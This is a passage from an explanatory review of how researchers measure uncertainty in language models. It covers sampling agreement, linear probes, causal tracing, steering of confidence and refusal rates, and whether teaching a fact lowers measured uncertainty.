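Repeated sampling can still show where a model's answers are split, and the answer-supply test can show whether the split affects a conclusion. Both tests measure the model's behaviour, so a consistent error doesn't invalidate their results. If a model always names the wrong composer, the tests should show no measurable uncertainty about the name under that prompt.

Disagreement between samples also remains a good reason to check an answer, as the results from Arana and colleagues showed. Uncertainty can guide how much computation to spend. Zhou and colleagues used certainty early in a response to decide how many answers to generate, and certainty near the end to weight the votes. Their method reached 79.5% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for a simple majority vote among 256 answers, and used only 17.6% as many tokens.

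Agreement between samples does not justify accepting an answer without checking it. About one in ten unanimous answers was wrong in the tests by Arana and colleagues, and the rate may be much higher on questions that invite a common misconception. Lowering the threshold of an entropy test doesn't help, because unanimous answers all have zero entropy, so the test flags either all of them or none.

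Chen and colleagues propose a stricter way to score uncertainty tests. Researchers would allow false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of right answers and count how many errors the test still catches. They also recommend conformal prediction, which uses marked answers to build a set of candidates that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. If a method often gives high confidence to wrong answers, its sets must be larger to reach that rate. The guarantee holds on average for questions similar to the marked ones, so it doesn't establish that any particular answer is true.

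When a conclusion depends heavily on a sub-question, a tester should therefore verify its answer in an outside source even if every sample agrees.

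## Whether the tests measure something inside the model

Neither repeated sampling nor the answer-supply test shows whether the network contains a signal of what it doesn't know. A language model's answers could vary as coin flips do, without anything inside the model representing doubt.

### Three positions

The simplest position treats uncertainty as a pattern in behaviour. Calling a model uncertain about who composed *Rusalka* means only that its answers would vary across samples and prompts. On this view, the tests measure uncertainty directly. But the position doesn't specify which prompts count, which matters because a model may repeat one wrong answer under one prompt and reply "I don't know" under another.

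Another view is that uncertainty is an internal variable. On this view, some value in the hidden state rises when the model lacks a fact, and later computation uses that value, for example to hedge or decline. Sampling and stated confidence would then both be imperfect measurements of the same variable.

There may also be no single quantity to find. A network could have separate signals for unfamiliar names, hard arithmetic and prompts that call for caution, and each test could pick up a different mixture of them. Some models give incoherent probabilities, which fits this view because no single set of beliefs can produce them.

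Four kinds of evidence would support an internal variable:

- Different tests of it agree.
- A reading of it predicts behaviour in settings that the tester did not use to build the reading.
- Changing it changes the model's answers and its reports of confidence.
- The reading falls when someone teaches the model the missing fact.

The behavioural position also predicts some of this, because a model's answers should settle once it learns a fact. The strongest test is to change the variable directly, since this can show that the model uses it.

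### What a probe can show

Most evidence about internal uncertainty comes from probes. A typical probe is a logistic regression on a hidden state h:

P(label) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The term w · h is a weighted sum of the thousands of numbers in the hidden state. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the output matches the labels on many examples, but does not change the language model. The weights define a direction, and the probe measures how far along it each hidden state lies.

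The labels determine what the probe learns to predict. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, used semantic entropy. For each question, they saved the hidden state from one greedy answer, then drew ten more answers at temperature 1 and used them to label the question as high or low in entropy. Once trained, the probe needs only one run of the model. It separated high-entropy from low-entropy questions with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. It did almost as well with the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model began to answer.

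The hidden state therefore contains the information before the model answers. This is expected, because the model computes its token probabilities from hidden states, so something in them must determine the spread. The more informative finding is that a simple weighted sum is enough to recover the information, but the model may not use that particular sum.

A probe can also succeed by learning a shortcut. On biomedical questions, the probe for Llama 2 7B scored very well even with hidden states from early layers. Kossen and colleagues think it had learned to recognise yes-or-no questions, which have few possible answers and so tend to have low entropy.

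Testing on new kinds of question is a partial safeguard. On familiar tasks, probes trained on entropy predicted errors about as well as probes trained on correctness. On new tasks, the entropy probes' AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher, although sampling did better than either. Kossen and colleagues suggest that entropy is easier to find because it is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the world.

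Later studies are more cautious about transfer. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, point out that earlier papers reached conflicting conclusions because they tested transfer in very different ways. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared probes under matched conditions. Probes that used raw hidden states were hard to beat on familiar data, but those that used compressed features held up better on unfamiliar data. Some of what a probe learns from the full hidden state therefore seems specific to its training questions.

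### Missing knowledge and unpredictable text

A probe might also distinguish kinds of uncertainty. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) contrasts "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has one natural continuation, with "Vänern is", which has many. A model can be unsure of the next token after either phrase, but only its uncertainty after the first comes from missing knowledge.

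The true probabilities of the next token are unknown, so the researchers used a much larger model's predictions in their place. They took tokens for which a small model's entropy was between two and three bits. They labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic if the large model's entropy was close to zero, and aleatoric if the large model's entropy was also between two and three bits. They then trained a probe, using only Wikipedia articles, to predict the label from the small model's hidden states. The table shows the probe's AUROC on four kinds of text, along with the best result from the small model's entropy alone.

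| Small and large model | Entropy alone, Wikipedia | Probe, Wikipedia | Probe, code | Probe, European Parliament | Probe, question-and-answer forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The hidden states contain information that the amount of spread does not. The task was easier than a practical one because it left out tokens that fell between the two categories. When those tokens were included, accuracy for LLaMA 7B and 65B fell from about 85% to 75%.

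The tokens on which only the large model was confident were often names, dates and technical terms, so a probe could do well by detecting that the sentence calls for a name, without detecting what the model knows. The researchers balanced the token just before each target, which rules out only the simplest shortcuts. The labels also treat anything the large model doesn't know as unpredictable. If neither model had learned when Dargomyzhsky died, the small model's uncertainty about the year would count as aleatoric.

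Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no training. They put a possible continuation in the prompt, added a marker for a new document, repeated the original text and measured how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were. Like repeated-answer prompting, this method assumes that a model copies more readily when it lacks knowledge. The AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.71 for LLaMA models but only 0.53 to 0.54 for Pythia. Without the document marker, LLaMA 7B's result fell to 0.56. If the models have a general signal for missing knowledge, this method doesn't detect it reliably.

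### Question difficulty

Like stated confidence, a probe may predict errors by measuring how hard a question is, without detecting any doubt in the model under test.

One way to check is to predict a model's errors from another model's hidden states. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Masked by Consensus* with three models of seven to nine billion parameters, using the hidden state at the end of each question. Over full sets of questions, a model's own hidden states predicted its errors little or no better than the best alternative did. The models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a signal that predicted one model's success usually predicted the other's.

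The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states now gave better predictions in all nine comparisons, by about 5%. On mathematics they gave no advantage. The factual advantage grew through the network's layers, which is consistent with the probe detecting whether the model had retrieved a memorised fact. All the probes did much worse on these questions than on the full sets, so the signal specific to one model is real but small.

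*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports even less self-knowledge when models, rather than probes, were trained to predict correctness. Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama 3 70B at predicting whether Llama's answers were right, probably because Qwen had learned more of the correct answers. When the researchers hid the answers, each model predicted the other's success about as well as its own. A tester who wants to attribute a probe's reading to one model should therefore train the same probe on a second model's hidden states and compare the results where the two models differ.

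### Correctness and the model's own judgement

A probe trained on correctness might detect whether the model judges its answer correct, rather than whether the answer is correct. The two usually coincide, so Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked for cases where they conflict. Four models answered mathematics and film questions, then judged their own answers in a separate prompt. Lu kept only the confident judgements. In one example, a model answered that 14 × 14 is 197, then gave a probability of 0.86 that this was right.

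A probe for correctness should give a higher score to a right answer that the model rejects than to a wrong answer that the model endorses. Lu trained probes on one of two subjects and tested them on the other. In all eight comparisons, a probe trained only on correctness tended to score the endorsed wrong answers higher. Answer length and token probabilities did not explain the pattern.

This result is bad news for catching errors, but it gives some support to the idea that models represent their own confidence. The hidden state at the end of an answer predicts the verdict the model later gives in a different prompt, and this relation carries over between mathematics and films. Lu selected for confident conflicts, so the study doesn't show how common they are. It also doesn't show whether the model uses this signal to reach its verdict, because Lu did not alter the hidden states.

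### Four places to observe uncertainty

Probes examine only one stage of the computation. In their November 2026 survey, Liang and colleagues distinguish four places where a tester can look. They start from the way a network builds up its hidden state. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's state separately. Every one of these components adds an update to a running total:

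h after layer ℓ = initial h + sum of all updates up to layer ℓ

| Place | What a tester observes there | What the next place leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Component updates | What each component adds | Which component added what |
| Hidden states | The running total | The overall size of the hidden state |
| Token probabilities | The chance of each next token | Differences in wording |
| Meanings | The chance of each distinct answer | – |

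A tester can calculate each from the one before it but not the other way round, so information can only be lost along the way. The best place to measure depends on the question. When the researchers asked a small model for an opinion, its token probabilities were spread over many phrasings, but its answers all took the same stance, so token entropy would exaggerate the uncertainty. In their mathematics example, a test of meanings would show only agreement on a wrong answer and miss whatever placed the hidden state near the "uncertain" direction. That could be doubt that never reached the output or a sign of a hard problem, and one example isn't enough to tell which.

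Liang and colleagues also measured how much deeper access to the model helps to predict whether its answers are correct. Each row in the table adds features from one more source to those in the rows above it, and the figures are AUROCs. The meanings row already uses 20 sampled answers.

| Place | Qwen2.5-7B, trivia | Llama 3.1 8B, trivia | Qwen2.5-7B, facts about entities | Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice |
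|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings | 0.871 | 0.882 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.894 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| Hidden states | 0.908 | 0.899 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| Component updates | 0.910 | 0.900 | 0.960 | 0.807 |

Using hidden states improved the predictions only slightly. If models had a lot of internal information about their errors that never reached the output, the improvement should have been much larger.

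*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (September 2026) supports this reading. In it, models judged whether proposed solutions were valid. The difference between their raw scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the solutions well without a probe, at 0.887 to 0.980. A probe added 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and only 0.008 for one with eight billion. The models' verdicts could still be poor because the threshold between "no" and "yes" was in the wrong place. Moving the threshold was enough to recover the seemingly hidden knowledge from the scores.

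Confident errors are the main exception. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examined the half of the questions on which each model was most confident. On TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions, 39% of these confident answers were wrong, and probes beat the models' own confidence by a median of 0.18 or 0.30 AUROC, depending on the type of probe. The paper's claim covers only settings where confident errors are common. Even there, a probe may have learned to recognize popular misconceptions instead of detecting suppressed doubt.

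### Whether different measures agree

If there were one internal variable, different measures of it should largely agree. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) compared two measures on four-option factual questions: the probability of the model's chosen option, corrected for overconfidence, and the confidence the model stated in a separate prompt by choosing from ten verbal grades. The correlation between them was only about 0.3 to 0.4.

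The probability measure and stated confidence both helped to predict whether a model would decline a question when it later had that option, and in all four models the two together predicted this better than either alone. Both could still be noisy measures of a single variable, just as two noisy thermometers together predict the temperature better than one. In Gemma 3 27B, the hidden states just before the model answered predicted 58% of the variation in the probability measure and 39% of the variation in stated confidence. They also predicted a substantial part of the variation in each measure that the other measure could not. If the differences between the measures were random noise, the hidden states could not predict them, so the model seems to have at least two related signals of confidence.

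*Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) looked for directions in the hidden states that track correctness on different sets of questions. These directions were often nearly at right angles, though directions did transfer between several mathematics tests. This is weaker evidence for separate signals than it seems, because hidden states have thousands of dimensions and two probes can find the same information in different ways. But together with the low correlation between measures, and the small overlap that Chen and colleagues found between lists of uncertain questions, it favours several partly related signals over one general variable.

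### Whether the answer and the confidence share components

Several signals could still come from the same machinery. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, asked whether the parts of a network that produce an answer also produce its confidence. They studied eight open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. For each question they sampled 32 answers and trained a probe on the last layer to predict the share that were right, following Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK). They then used a method called causal tracing:

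1. Run the model normally and save its hidden states.
2. Run it again with the words that name the subject of the question blanked out.
3. Repeat the blanked run, but restore one saved hidden state at a particular layer and token.

If restoring a hidden state brings back the right answer, that place carries information the answer needs. If answer and confidence share components, each restoration should recover the same fraction of both:

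(m_restored − m_blanked) / (m_normal − m_blanked) = (p_restored − p_blanked) / (p_normal − p_blanked)

Here m is the probability of the correct answer's first token and p is the probe's output. Suppose blanking out the subject lowers m from 0.9 to 0.1 and p from 0.8 to 0.2. If restoring one hidden state brings p halfway back, to 0.5, then m should also come halfway back, to 0.5.

On a sample of 100 factual questions, the rule explained more than 60% of the variation in m in most cases. The researchers also removed individual attention and feed-forward layers. The change in the probe's output predicted the loss of accuracy better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and question set, though it typically explained only a third of the variation in that loss.

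Teplica and colleagues conclude that confidence comes mainly from the process of answering rather than from a separate calculation, but their setup makes that result likely. The probe reads the last layer, which is also where the model computes its answer, so damage to information earlier in the network will tend to affect both the answer and the probe's output. The "confidence" is also the output of a probe that the researchers trained, and the model doesn't output or use it. The tracing excluded questions on which the model gave the correct answer almost no probability, so it provides little evidence about stable errors. Even if the conclusion is right, shared components are also consistent with the behavioural position, because confidence could just be how strongly the answering process favours one answer.

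### Changing the internal state

The main test of an internal variable is to change it and see what the model does. Kumaran and colleagues did this in Gemma 3 27B by steering. They took 25 questions the model had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence, and subtracted the second group's average hidden state from the first's. They then added this direction to the model's hidden states, or subtracted it, while the model responded to 500 other questions that it could decline to answer.

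Steering mostly changed how often Gemma answered. The model declined 28.2% of the questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%.

The effect is large, but confidence may not explain all of it. The researchers measured confidence by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of declining, so the direction could partly encode a readiness to pick the "decline" option. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from declining to answering, but that shift nearly determines which option the model picks, so the figure adds little. The experiment also measured only refusals, so it did not test the effect on the confidence the model states.

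A separate result makes the confidence explanation more plausible. GPT-4o's confidence, measured before it could decline, predicted which questions it later declined. Confidence had about ten times the effect of question difficulty, which was measured by GPT-4o's accuracy over 20 runs with the options in different orders. Refusals also did not depend on hidden knowledge of the right answer. In Gemma, the hidden state before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, and the information it added about correctness beyond the two confidence measures did not help predict refusals.

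Not every direction a probe finds has this kind of effect. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) describes a probe that predicts how difficult a problem is for a reasoning model. Pushing the model's hidden states along the probe's direction changed the probe's reading but not the length of the model's reasoning. The researchers tried only one strength of push in this test, and a stronger one might have changed the length. Still, the result shows why a tester can't assume that a model uses whatever a probe can detect.

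### How hard it is to change an answer

Steering can also provide a measure of uncertainty. In October 2026, Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, proposed the causal robustness margin, the smallest internal push that changes the meaning of a model's answer:

α* = min |α| such that the answer under push α differs in meaning from the original

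They chose the direction using the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a change in a hidden state will affect the tokens the model later produces. They found the token that the last ten layers most often favoured at the end of the prompt, then pushed the hidden states towards and away from it. They started with a push of 1% of the hidden state's length and increased it one percentage point at a time to 50%.

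On trivia questions, Llama 3.1 8B's average margin was 0.151 for right answers and 0.047 for wrong ones. Across three models and five sets of questions, the margin detected errors with an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.75. Adding the margin to self-consistency always improved the results. Adding it to token probabilities helped less, and made the results slightly worse on medical questions.

That difference suggests that the margin partly repeats information in the token probabilities. If a model only slightly favours Dvořák over Dargomyzhsky, a small push is enough to change the name. The margin was also fairly large for both right and wrong answers on TruthfulQA, so a firmly held misconception can have as large a margin as a fact, which is appropriate for a measure of the model's own uncertainty.

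### Teaching the missing fact

A measure of missing knowledge should fall when the model acquires the knowledge, and the quickest way to test this is to put the fact in the prompt. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B passages containing the answers to trivia questions, accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy, which had been concentrated around 0.9, also fell, although the probe was trained without such passages. This shows that the probe responds to more than the question's topic. But, as with P(IK), the passage makes the question easier for any model. It also changes the form of the prompt, so irrelevant passages would be a useful control.

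Komanduri and colleagues instead changed what the models had learned. They trained three models on Wikipedia material about selected people, places and works, then asked factual questions about those subjects. For comparison, they asked similar questions about subjects that the training had left out. A larger margin means less uncertainty.

| Model | Accuracy, taught subjects | Margin, taught subjects | Accuracy, other subjects | Margin, other subjects |
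|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.1% → 55.4% | 0.042 → 0.060 | 11.4% → 10.3% | 0.043 → 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.0% → 32.8% | 0.031 → 0.049 | 5.1% → 6.1% | 0.030 → 0.046 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 6.1% → 43.0% | 0.012 → 0.019 | 6.2% → 7.2% | 0.015 → 0.013 |

Llama's results match what the theory predicts. Its margin rose only for the subjects it had studied, and within those, mainly on questions it now answered correctly. The margin rose from 0.040 to 0.072 on questions that went from wrong to right, and fell from 0.040 to 0.036 on those that stayed wrong. Gemma's results show the same pattern, but the changes are tiny.

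Qwen fails the test. Its margin rose by 0.018 for the subjects it was trained on and by 0.016 for the others, even though its accuracy on those barely changed. Training seems to have made Qwen's answers harder to shift whether or not it had learned anything relevant. Without the comparison group, the rise would have looked like evidence that learning the facts had reduced Qwen's uncertainty.

Teaching the models false facts would be a useful further test. If a model learned that Dargomyzhsky died in 1866 and gave that year every time, a measure of the model's uncertainty should fall just as it would if the model had learned the correct year. A measure that fell only for true facts would measure correctness instead.
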